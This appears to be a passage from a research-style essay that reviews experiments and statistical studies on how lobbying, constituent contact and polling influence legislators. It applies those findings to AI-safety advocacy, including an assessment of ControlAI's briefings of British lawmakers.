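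The experiments on tweets have more serious problems. In the first, all 210 legislators received an email asking for a tweet, and for half of the possible responses, the lobbyist had also sent a research report. Legislators posted three tweets with the report and six without it. The study therefore tested whether a report adds anything to a request alone, and its evidence was nine tweets. Many recipients probably never read the report.

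Repeating the message didn't help. Among legislators who received the report on the same subject in both years, one (1.2%) tweeted, compared with two (2.4%) among those who never received it. Zelizer's dissertation, by contrast, found that legislators responded to repeated messages from the caucus.

The college's lobbyist excluded party leaders from the experiment because he needed to be sure of lobbying them, and the trade association excluded key committee leaders as well. The bills were also nearly final when the experiments took place. If lobbying works mainly by winning over a few gatekeepers early, or by helping allies write bills, as Hall and Deardorff argue, these experiments would not have measured that influence. They suggest that emailing research to a whole legislature shortly before a vote is a poor use of money.

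Personal contact may determine whether lobbying works. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022) in which lobbyists approached legislative staff about an education budget item. Legislators' public support rose by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but making the case in the capitol building had no effect.

### Getting past the scheduler

Zelizer got a meeting with everyone he asked. A campaign that writes to Congress from outside should expect far less access, as Kalla and Broockman found in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In summer 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, to each meet with about a dozen CREDO members from their district.

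Everyone who planned to attend had given money to political campaigns. CREDO called them "active political donors" in 64 randomly chosen requests and "concerned constituents" in the other 127. The emails were otherwise identical, and none claimed that the group had given money to the representative being contacted.

| Most senior person the group met | Constituents | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
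| The chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| The legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| A legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Another district staffer | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Both groups had a roughly even chance of getting some kind of meeting, but the donors met more senior people. Eight of the 64 donor groups met the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 constituent groups. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the representative, not counting the chief of staff, where chance would produce the gap 7% of the time.

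Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the better meetings won any votes. The bill gained only nine cosponsors during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several came from offices that had never answered the request.

If an AI campaign got the results in the column on ordinary constituents, most of its meetings would be with a legislative assistant or someone in the district office. The earlier budget of £1,000 per briefing assumed that the legislator would attend. CREDO sent only two emails and made no phone calls, so a more persistent campaign would probably do better. It could also mention any political donors among its supporters, although AI executives who donate to legislators' campaigns can mention their donations too.

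### Telling legislators what their voters think

A campaign can also tell a legislator what her own voters think. The λ rule assumed she already knows. If she doesn't, showing her a good poll might change her position without changing anyone's beliefs about AI.

*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson 2011) reports a field experiment in New Mexico. In the summer of 2008, the governor called a special session of the legislature to consider his spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted.

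Butler and Nickerson infer that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they do but don't know it well enough. This matters for any estimate of λ, because when a study finds little connection between votes and district opinion, the legislators may not care what voters think, or they may care but guess wrong. A campaign can help correct wrong guesses fairly cheaply.

But New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the experiment compared at most 56 legislators with 56 others. It also covered only one set of proposals in one session.

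For a while the effect seemed even bigger. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for the possibility that legislators who received the results had shared them with colleagues in the control group. Such sharing would make a simple comparison of the two groups understate the effect. He estimated a total effect about twice as large as the original study had reported.

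Two years later, Coppock withdrew that conclusion. Because of a coding error, his analysis had treated every legislator as equally close to every other in ideology, although it was meant to test whether information traveled between like-minded members. After fixing the error, he found too little evidence to say that legislators who heard about the poll results secondhand changed their votes. The correction concerns only this spread between colleagues, not the original finding. A campaign with district polls should send them to every legislator it wants to influence rather than rely on colleagues to pass them along.

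Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, got a much more discouraging result. They invited 2,346 legislators to a website that showed what their constituents thought on a range of issues, based on a large national survey. Only 11% looked at the website in the first of their two studies, and 2.3% in the second. A later survey found that the legislators who had seen their own constituents' opinions were no better at estimating them.

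In an exchange in the blog post *Is it accurate to say, "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want"?*, the economist Jonathan Weinstein objected that only 55 legislators had completed every stage of the study. Kalla and Porter replied that they could have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points in legislators' estimates, which were off by 18 points on average. That rules out a dramatic improvement, but the study could have missed a reduction in the error from 18 points to 13, which many campaigns would pay for.

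### Why one poll worked and the other did not

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

- **A vote was coming.** New Mexico's legislators were about to vote on the proposals in the survey. The website offered general information to people who had no particular decision to make.
- **The numbers took no effort to find.** Butler and Nickerson gave each legislator the results for her district. Kalla and Porter gave each one a username and password for a website, and most never logged in. One reader of the blog post suggested that all the study had shown was that busy politicians don't open strangers' emails.
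- **Opinions had not set.** A governor's new spending plan is something on which few legislators would have a fixed idea of what their district thinks. On prominent national issues they have had years to form an impression, right or wrong, and one visit to a website may not dislodge it.
- **The researchers measured different things.** Butler and Nickerson looked at votes, and Kalla and Porter at knowledge. A legislator could glance at a poll, vote accordingly, and be unable to recall the figure a month later. The New Mexico survey might also have worked as a reminder that someone was paying attention to her vote.

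Another reader pointed out that a legislator may care about the opinions of people who might vote for her, above all activists and regular voters in her own party, rather than those of the average constituent. If so, a poll of the whole district, even an accurate one, doesn't measure the opinions she cares about.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but they all support giving each legislator one number about her own voters shortly before she votes. Most AI polls are national, so a campaign would usually have to pay for district surveys itself. It would also have to choose the question honestly, because legislators who have seen AIPI's and TechNet's conflicting polls have good reason to distrust another poll.

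A district poll can also hurt the campaign that pays for it. Mandatory safety standards are popular almost everywhere, so showing legislators their own district's results would probably help a bill that requires such standards. But most voters in AIPI's survey preferred these standards to a ban on more powerful AI systems, and a legislator who learned that her district agreed might decide against a ban.

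### Calls from constituents

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomized phone calls from Michigan voters to legislators. They worked with a nonprofit that supported a bill requiring every school district to have a policy against bullying. The nonprofit called registered voters and told them about Matt Epling, a middle school student who killed himself after older students assaulted him. It then offered to connect them immediately, at no charge, to their local legislator's office.

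The researchers randomly assigned Michigan's legislators to a control group or to groups for which they planned 22, 33 or 65 calls, spread evenly over two weeks. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

At that rate, a campaign has to target about eight legislators to gain one vote, which would take about 180 to 540 calls, depending on which of the three group sizes is enough. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

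These figures fit the earlier example of a legislator who judges her district by her mail much better than they fit one who weighs every constituent equally. A few dozen callers are too small a fraction of a Michigan district to have changed its average opinion much, so they must have changed the legislator's impression of that opinion, or of how much people cared.

Leicht's worry about astroturf applies here because an organization prompted all the calls, and most of the callers presumably had no plans to contact a legislator that day. The calls still worked, but the offices may not have known that anyone had arranged them, because the script included the caller's name and a request to support the bill but no mention of the nonprofit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether prompted calls work once an opponent has exposed the organization behind them.

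Few other groups were campaigning on the bill, so two dozen calls may have been most of what an office heard about it. A conservative Christian group did lobby against the bill, and some Republican legislators saw it as a way to promote gay rights. Bergan and Cole checked whether the calls had a different effect on ten kinds of legislators, such as newcomers or those who had won narrowly. Only party appeared to make a difference, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If legislators respond to callers because they fear losing their seats, it is a little surprising that the study found no larger effect in marginal seats than in safe ones, but it was too small to settle the question.

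Yan (2020) comes closest to directly testing whether a call from an advocate or a call from a voter works better. According to Camp and colleagues' summary of the study, a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. This comparison matters most for dividing a budget between policymakers and the public, and it favors the public. However, the study involved phone calls, and the evidence on face-to-face briefings is more encouraging.

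### From veterans' benefits to superintelligence

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about a famous policy such as Obamacare. He expects information to matter most on broadly supported bills that few people are following, and among legislators with little staff. A state bill that requires AI companies to report incidents or protects their whistleblowers could fit that description fairly well, but a federal ban on superintelligence doesn't fit it at all.

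As with the veterans bills, many legislators have not yet taken a position on AI risk. After the Southern legislature's joint committee on veterans' affairs closed, the share of veterans bills that the typical House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer infers that members had relied on the committee for information and held back without it. If legislators stay out of AI policy for the same reason, an official committee or a well-staffed caucus on AI might do more to involve them than a series of visits from a campaign group. It would also be the kind of source they trusted.

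The lack of organized opposition in these experiments is a bigger obstacle to applying their results to AI. In the year of Zelizer's first experiment, 579 lobbyists represented 737 groups in that legislature, and none of them worked for veterans. Nobody visited the 76 legislators afterward to rebut the briefings, which AI companies can afford to do. None of the experiments tested a briefing that a well-funded industry then answered, so they can't show how much of a 5-point gain would remain.

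Partisanship could also weaken briefings. Schiff and Schiff found in 2021 that offices in both parties engaged with emails about the ethics of AI as much as with emails about its economics. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), they and Robin Jacobson study how AI policymaking lost its early bipartisan appearance. If support for AI rules increasingly divides along party lines, and briefings mostly help people who are already inclined to agree, a campaign will find it harder to win votes from the other party. In one of Zelizer's later experiments, discussing bills in groups appeared to make the coalitions behind them less partisan, so a campaign might do well to brief Democrats and Republicans together.

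The experiments were also short, with most measuring what legislators did within weeks or by the end of the session. A treaty on advanced AI could take years to negotiate, and many of the people a campaign briefs at the start would be gone by the end. About one in eight members of the Northeastern legislature in the second college experiment had not been there for the first, a year earlier.

Cosponsoring a bill is also much easier than passing it. One of Zelizer's bills would have helped students in military training keep a state scholarship, which almost anyone would be glad to support in public. It failed, apparently because it would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Serious AI rules would cost much more, and the companies paying for them can hire lobbyists to oppose them.

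All of these experiments took place in the US, so British campaigners have a further reason for caution. An MP who believes a briefing, or whose constituents have been calling, may still vote as the party whips ask.

A campaign could run its own experiment. It cannot brief all 650 members of the House of Commons at once, so it could choose at random which ones to meet first. It could also pick half of the constituencies at random and ask supporters there to call their members. After six months, it would compare how many members in each group had done something that took effort, such as proposing an amendment. If one member in ten would have acted anyway, a study of that size could reliably detect a rise of about 7 percentage points. To detect an effect as small as the one Zelizer found, the campaign would have to follow several bills at once, as he did.

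## Statistical studies of public opinion and policy

In some experiments, legislators responded to a few dozen phone calls or a well-timed poll, but each experiment covered only a handful of bills over weeks or months. To find out how closely officials follow their constituents in general, political scientists compare polls with laws and legislators' votes across many places and years. Public opinion isn't randomly assigned, however, so these comparisons may find agreement between legislators and voters that the voters did not cause.

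### Agreement without influence

*Congruence* is agreement between policy and majority opinion, whatever its cause. *Responsiveness* is the degree to which a change in constituent opinion causes a change in what officials do.

Two hypothetical legislatures are each voting on a bill that would require AI companies to report safety incidents. In legislature A, the largest AI company wants the bill because its smaller rivals would struggle to comply, and party leaders order all members to vote yes. In legislature B, members pay close attention to their districts, but industry pressure makes each of them 50 percentage points less likely to vote yes.

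| District support for the bill | Chance of a yes vote in legislature A | Chance of a yes vote in legislature B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 5% |
| 65% | 100% | 15% |
| 75% | 100% | 25% |
| 85% | 100% | 35% |

Every vote in legislature A matches what most of the public wants, although public opinion caused none of them. A campaign there could raise public support from 55% to 85% without changing any votes. In legislature B, each extra percentage point of public support raises the chance of a yes vote by one percentage point, but on average only 20% of votes match what the majority wants.

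Researchers usually estimate responsiveness as a slope, the amount officials' behavior changes for each one-point difference in opinion. The slope is 0 in legislature A and 1 in legislature B. Because the two measures can differ this much, Matsusaka (2024) warns that higher responsiveness does not necessarily mean better representation.

A slope relating legislators' votes to district opinion also does not prove that opinion influenced the votes. A district with many software engineers may favor AI and elect a software engineer who favors it too. Her votes would then match district opinion even if she never considered what her constituents thought.

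### How often policy matches the majority

In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka compared policy with opinion on ten prominent issues in all 50 US states. States had the policy that most of their citizens preferred 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if policies had been chosen at random.

Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, examined 39 policies on subjects including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. But it was highly responsive to opinion, since states where more people wanted a policy were more likely to have it, even after Lax and Phillips allowed for other influences.

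Both findings can be true if a bare majority is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that states adopt a policy only when at least 65% of citizens want it. Policy would then follow opinion, since states with 70% support would have the policy and states with 40% would not. But states with support between 50% and 65% would lack a policy that most of their citizens want. Raising support from 55% to 70% would change the law, so a campaign would have reason to keep persuading people after it had won a majority. Among the voters AIPI polled, 78% preferred mandatory AI safety standards to no regulation, which would be enough support under this rule, while the 63% who preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation would fall just short.

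Lax and Phillips also found that policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues. That fits the idea that legislators fear voters who are paying attention, though some issues become salient only because politicians have started fighting over them.

Individual legislators match their voters somewhat more often than state policies do. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. For 32 such laws in nine states, Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 legislators' votes with majority opinion in their districts. The two agreed 66% of the time. These laws are atypical because each one drew enough opposition for someone to organize a petition.

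### Two routes from voters to votes

The classic study of individual legislators is *Constituency Influence in Congress*, by Miller and Stokes (1963). After the 1958 election, they interviewed members of the House of Representatives, their opponents, and a sample of constituents in 116 districts. They ranked districts and representatives on three subjects and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship.

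| Correlation of district opinion with | Social welfare | Foreign involvement | Civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representative's votes | about 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| What the representative thought the district wanted | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| The representative's own opinion | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The last two rows separate accountability, which works through what a representative thinks her district wants, from selection, which works through her own opinions. On civil rights, district opinion influenced votes mainly through what representatives thought their districts wanted. This route explained more than twice as much of the variation in votes as the routes through their own opinions. On social welfare, representatives' own opinions were the more important link. On foreign policy, votes had no detectable connection with district opinion.

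As a political issue, superintelligence currently resembles foreign aid in 1958 more than school desegregation. It is remote from daily life, and a treaty on it would be foreign policy. If AI came to divide Americans as deeply as civil rights did, legislators would have strong reasons to find out what their districts thought, though a campaign might not welcome that much division.

Voters in 1958 also knew little about the candidates. In contested districts, 46% of those who voted had read or heard nothing about either one, so it is hard to see how they could have punished a representative for a vote on foreign aid.

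The study's measure of district opinion is rough because it relies on fewer than 2,000 constituents across 116 districts, or about 17 in each. Miller and Stokes tested their samples by using them to estimate each district's Democratic vote, and the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the official results. But districts differ a great deal in how they vote, so even small samples can detect the differences. Opinion on foreign policy may differ much less between districts, so noise could account for some of the missing connection.

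Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984) used a larger dataset from 1978 in *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*. They found that representatives reflected district opinion closely on social welfare and women's issues, but much less on abortion or on law and order. Americans cared about abortion in 1978, so public interest in an issue doesn't guarantee that legislators will follow their districts.

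### Change over decades

Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, followed the American states from 1936 to 2014 to see whether voters or officials changed position first, which a comparison at a single moment can't show. The study covered about 300 issues. The liberalism of a state's public predicted later changes in its policies, especially on social issues, and MIT News reports that the relationship was stronger outside the South.

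Policy changed slowly, and large shifts built up from small ones over many years. If policy closed 5% of the remaining gap between itself and public opinion each year (an illustrative figure), it would take about 14 years to close half the gap. A campaign that expects superintelligence in five years would see less than a quarter of the gap close by then.

Changes in which party governed accounted for only a fraction of the effect of public opinion on policy. Caughey and Warshaw infer that responsiveness comes largely from sitting officials adapting (accountability) rather than from voters replacing them (selection). A public campaign could therefore influence policy without a change of legislators. Responsiveness also rose over the period, although neither direct democracy nor campaign finance rules seemed to affect it.

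These results concern the general liberalism of a state's policies, and policy on a new technical subject may not follow the same pattern. Voters could become much more worried about AI without becoming more liberal. A legislature can also pass a single popular bill in a few months.

### The affluent and the organized

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) used survey questions on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 to study whose opinions influence national policy. After controlling for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, they found almost no relationship between what average Americans wanted and what the government did.

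The usual reply is that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten proposals. On the rest, the affluent got their way only slightly more often than the middle class.

This weakens the claim that the rich rule at everyone else's expense, but it doesn't show that the middle class has any influence. The middle class could get the policies it wants only because the rich want them too. When two groups nearly always agree, there are few cases that a statistical model can use to separate one group's influence from the other's.

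The reply also does not challenge the other half of Gilens and Page's argument, that organized groups, especially business groups, have independent influence on policy. That half matters more for an AI campaign, because its main opponents are companies.

Ordinary citizens may gain influence by being politically active. *Representation in an Era of Political and Economic Inequality* (2017) compared citizens' views in a 2012 survey with their representatives' votes. According to a summary in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), it found that at every income level, people who took part in politics in ways other than voting agreed more with their representatives. This suggests that mobilizing the public could help, but people may also be more willing to volunteer and donate when they already like their representative.

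### What officials think voters want

A legislator who wants to follow her voters has to know what they think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Most of the candidates they surveyed did not conduct polls.

Senior staff in Congress make similar mistakes. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016. Over 80% said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to their advice. The researchers asked the aides to guess what share of their district or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from large national surveys.

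Actual support for infrastructure spending was between 72% and 86% everywhere, but the aides' guesses ranged across the whole scale. About 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. On repealing President Obama's health care law, every Democratic aide underestimated support and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it, which suggests that aides tend to assume voters agree with them.

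Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues see a conservative bias in aides' estimates on four of the five issues. Part of it may instead reflect how high actual support was. Support for background checks was at least 73% in every district, so an aide who picked a number at random would usually have guessed too low. If this is right, aides probably also underestimate support for mandatory AI safety standards, because actual support is so high.

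The aides did not have a fair idea of what voters thought about these five issues, although Congress had recently considered bills on all of them. This casts doubt on Kollman's assumption that politicians already have one. A campaign may therefore have to show legislators what their voters think as well as how much those voters care.

Aides who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with citizens' groups tended to make bigger errors, though this is only a correlation. The survey also included an experiment on campaign contributions. The researchers showed aides a list of statements and asked only how many were true of them, so that they could admit something embarrassing in private. Some of the lists included an extra statement about contributions, and the difference in the counts implied that about 45% of aides had changed their minds about legislation after a group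 gave money to their boss. This figure is very rough because only one in ten of the aides invited took part.

### What happens to a letter

*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* draws on the same survey and on interviews with 18 senior aides in 2017. The aides' offices rarely polled constituents about policy, but they entered each call, email and letter into a database, labeled by topic and side, and often consulted the tally before a vote.

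The survey asked aides to imagine that letters about a bill had arrived. The researchers randomly varied their number, how similar the wording was and who had sent them. Aides then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to mention the letters to their boss and how much the letters would count in their advice.

| Change in the letters | Likelihood of mentioning them | Weight in the aide's advice |
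|---|---|---|
| 20 letters instead of 2 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
| 200 letters instead of 20 | +0.44 (may be chance) | +0.15 (may be chance) |
| Similar wording instead of different | −0.49 | −0.46 |

The first 20 letters had most of the effect of 200. This makes PauseAI UK's hope of having 20 dedicated volunteers in each constituency seem more sensible, at least if British offices respond to letters in the same way and the volunteers write their own.

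The results also partly support Leicht's warning about manufactured pressure. Aides gave less weight to letters that looked alike, and those interviewed said they paid little attention to form emails. When one office replied to such an email, the constituent insisted that they had never written. The House receives mass mailings through a separate electronic channel, which may make them easier to ignore.

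However, the aides were predicting their own behavior, and the prompted calls in Bergan and Cole's experiment appeared to change real votes. The calls may have had more influence because speaking to someone takes more commitment than clicking on a form.

### Legislators who lead their voters

Some of the agreement between voters and politicians arises because voters adopt the politicians' positions. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether their opinions or their choice of candidate changed first. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Many people who already supported Bush or his opponent, Al Gore, adopted their candidate's position once they learned it, while few switched to the candidate who shared their view of the proposal.

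Broockman and Butler ran an experiment with state legislators in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* After a survey, some constituents received a letter in which their legislator disagreed with them on an issue. Their opinions moved toward the legislator's, and the legislator's approval rating did not fall. Detailed explanations worked no better than brief ones, so the legislator's reasons seem to have mattered less than the constituents' knowing where the legislator stood.

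A legislator who privately worries about AI may therefore be freer to say so than she thinks. But the experiment measured approval after a friendly letter, and a rival's attack ad about the same position could have a different effect.

Leaders' ability to persuade the public is also limited when people feel strongly. *Constituent Opinion and Congressional Leadership* (Allen 2015) examines letters sent in 1963 and 1964 to Carl Albert of Oklahoma, the House majority leader. Albert was popular and supported the Civil Rights Act, but the letters from his own district opposed it as strongly as those from the rest of Oklahoma and the South. He had not won over the constituents who wrote, though he may have persuaded some quieter voters, since angry people write more letters.

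The λ model assumed that voters influence legislators but not the reverse. If legislators also influence voters, a briefing that convinces one legislator may indirectly persuade some of her voters. Comparisons of legislators' votes with public opinion would then overstate how far legislators follow voters, because some of the agreement would come from voters following their legislator.

### AI in Congress before ChatGPT

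In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether Congress pays more attention to AI when the public does. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019, along with articles in the New York Times. He counted them by week and used keywords to identify those about economic innovation, ethics or international competition.

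Schiff used a time-series model that allows for each group's existing trend and momentum, then tests whether an unusually busy week among the public goes with an unusually busy week in Congress. Simply comparing the counts would have been misleading because interest in AI was growing everywhere, and any two things that grow together look related even if neither affects the other.

The table shows what happened in Congress when public messages on a subject rose by one standard deviation.

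| Subject | Extra congressional messages that week | Rise above average | Probability of so large an effect by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Economic innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 15% |
| International competition | 0.03 | 4% | 73% |

Messages from the same week can't show which group's attention changed first, so Schiff used another model that predicts each group's attention from that of the public, Congress and the newspaper in the two previous weeks. Public attention to AI in general again predicted attention in Congress, explaining about 9–10% of its variation, while Congress had no detectable influence on the public. The public also appeared to influence Congress on economic innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

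Schiff concludes that the public plays no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI. This would be bad news for a campaign that relies on public alarm. The contrast with economics is weaker than it sounds, though, because members of Congress posted only 413 messages about ethics in three years, so the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be chance.

The share of Congress's AI messages that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Academics and civil society groups were pushing the issue at the time, so inside lobbying could plausibly explain Congress's shift, but Schiff did not test this.

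People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the country, probably with more enthusiasts and fewer worried parents. A news event could have prompted both groups to post. And one or two extra tweets a week don't show an effect on legislation.

The study ended almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schiff did not treat AI safety as a separate subject. More recent evidence from the states is a little more encouraging, though not specific to AI. *Bottom Up?* (2026) analyzed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 and found that state legislators took up issues raised by the public in their own states as well as by members of Congress. Schiff also cites a study of 100 topics in which Congress modestly followed more attentive groups, such as each party's supporters, but not the general public. This suggests that a campaign would do better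 to build an issue public than to try to interest everyone a little.

### When officials follow voters

Officials follow their constituents to some extent, but a national majority worried about AI will not produce a law on its own. Low salience is the most obvious obstacle. On most issues congressional offices hear almost nothing from constituents, and the aides interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* said they then ask organized groups for their views. On an AI bill that draws little public attention, the groups an aide thinks to call have the influence, so a campaign should introduce itself to aides before the bill appears.

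Voters also need to make requests that a legislator's office can count. When Republicans tried to repeal Obama's health care law in 2017, one chief of staff sorted the mail into three groups: supporters of the repeal bill, opponents who wanted to keep the law, and opponents who thought the bill didn't go far enough. A letter that says only that AI is frightening wouldn't fit into any group like these. If a campaign's supporters attack a modest safety bill for not being a ban, the office might count them as opponents, so the campaign has to tell them which vote to ask for on each bill.

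Party loyalty can override both voters' opinions and a representative's own. In Miller and Stokes's data, representatives' own opinions and their impressions of their districts together predicted foreign policy votes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6. Among representatives inclined to follow the president's administration, the correlation was only 0.2. Constituents' letters are most likely to affect a vote when the bill cuts across party lines, which gives campaigners a reason to act before the parties have settled on opposing positions on AI.

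Organized opposition can change what legislators believe their voters want. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides considered letters from a large local company's employees more representative of the district than letters from people who called themselves constituents or members of a citizens' group. An AI company that asks its staff to write therefore has an advantage. A campaign could respond by recruiting workers, such as nurses or engineers, to write about AI in their jobs.

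Research by Christopher Warshaw suggests that senators are about twice as responsive to shifts in opinion during the two years before they face re-election. Yet aides whose bosses expected close races, and so had more reason to please voters, were generally no better at guessing what voters thought. A poll of constituents or a set of handwritten letters is therefore well suited to a senator seeking re-election. A senator who has just won a six-year term has less reason to care about either, so a campaign would do better to offer her a briefing.

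## Records of campaigns that briefed lawmakers or recruited the public

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade lawmakers about AI risk. Most of the figures come from ControlAI or people close to it, but there are enough figures to check against each other, and Parliament keeps its own record of what lawmakers did afterward.

### How ControlAI recruits British lawmakers

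ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began, so it wrote to lawmakers to ask for meetings. At each meeting, staff members, usually two, explain the extinction risk and ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. Afterward they encourage signatories to speak publicly and then to act in Parliament, for example by proposing an amendment.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes specialized AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security." It asks the UK to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

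The word "extinction" in the statement worried people most. Leticia García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign it with that word, but more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026. This supports Alfour's complaint that policy organizations have worried too much about respectability.

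The rest of the statement commits signatories to little. It doesn't mention a ban or name a bill, and a Labour MP who signed it would be repeating a promise her party had already made. García Martínez, who gave the briefings as a ControlAI policy advisor, says the conversations moved on to prohibiting superintelligence as lawmakers came to understand the issue.

She also now suggests specific actions earlier in her briefings, because one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what a single lawmaker could do about such a huge problem. Meetings differed less by party than she had expected. Lawmakers' personal backgrounds mattered more, such as whether they knew computer science or had worked on environmental problems that require countries to cooperate.

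### How many lawmakers the briefings won over

By May 5, 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings.

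The post is the fullest public account of the campaign, but its authors aren't neutral. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, that ControlAI staff helped found the group, that it works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

ControlAI's conversion rate is 48.5%, counting only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. This is lower than the 78% obtained by dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings, because some lawmakers signed by email without a meeting or agreed before the briefing started.

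García Martínez had given 126 introductory briefings directly to parliamentarians by February 2026. If 48.5% of briefings led to a signature, those 126 would have produced about 61 signatures, and 160 meetings would have produced about 78. So roughly 45 to 65 of the 125 signatures probably did not result from briefing the signer.

Briefings may still have produced many of these supporters indirectly. García Martínez says the first ten or so were the hardest to win, because taking a stance felt risky when nobody else had. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and some people whom ControlAI had never contacted got involved. This resembles the influence between officemates that Zelizer measured. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualized deepfakes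 and the visible speed of AI progress.

García Martínez's earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers the campaign up to May 2025, when the conversion rate was about one in three. The rate then rose, although it should have fallen if sympathetic lawmakers were the first to accept meetings. Respected names on the list probably made signing feel safer. Part of the rise may only reflect delay, because a lawmaker briefed in April 2025 who signed in July would have lowered the May rate and raised the later one.

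There may also be sympathetic lawmakers the campaign has not yet reached. ControlAI says it began by approaching all UK lawmakers, but by February 2026 it had held only about 59 introductory briefings with MPs or their staff, out of 650 MPs. Roughly half of the lawmakers who are briefed sign, but only about 47 MPs, or about 7% of the total, had signed by May.

The campaign's length is also uncertain because sources give different starting dates, and a later date makes the campaign look faster. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic briefing to November, ControlAI also gives November, and lgonza starts counting in December.

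### Staff time and constituents' emails

Three people working for 16 months, the period lgonza uses, make four staff-years, so the campaign gained about 31 signatories per staff-year. Measuring from September 2024 lowers this to 25. Including all of ControlAI's 9 to 15 employees lowers it to between 6 and 10, although most of them did not work on the British Parliament.

If one advisor costs £70,000 a year including overheads (an illustrative figure), four staff-years cost £280,000, or £1,750 per meeting and £2,240 per signatory. The earlier model's estimate of £1,000 per briefing was therefore probably somewhat low.

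ControlAI also offers the public an online tool for contacting lawmakers and has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. According to lgonza, the UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which alone led an estimated 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signatory, compared with about eight working days of an advisor's time per signatory.

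These figures don't show which method is cheaper for a campaign. Citizens write the emails in their own time, while ControlAI pays to attract subscribers and maintain the tool. Its cost per email therefore depends on how often each subscriber is willing to write. Some emails must also have gone to MPs who had already signed, so they couldn't have added to the total.

The emails may also have made the briefings more effective. García Martínez says constituents' messages made the problem more salient to MPs as meetings became easier to get, and on its *Superintelligent AI* page, ControlAI credits its support partly to thousands of messages from the public. An MP who accepts a meeting because her constituents have been writing, and then signs, counts as a success for the briefing alone.

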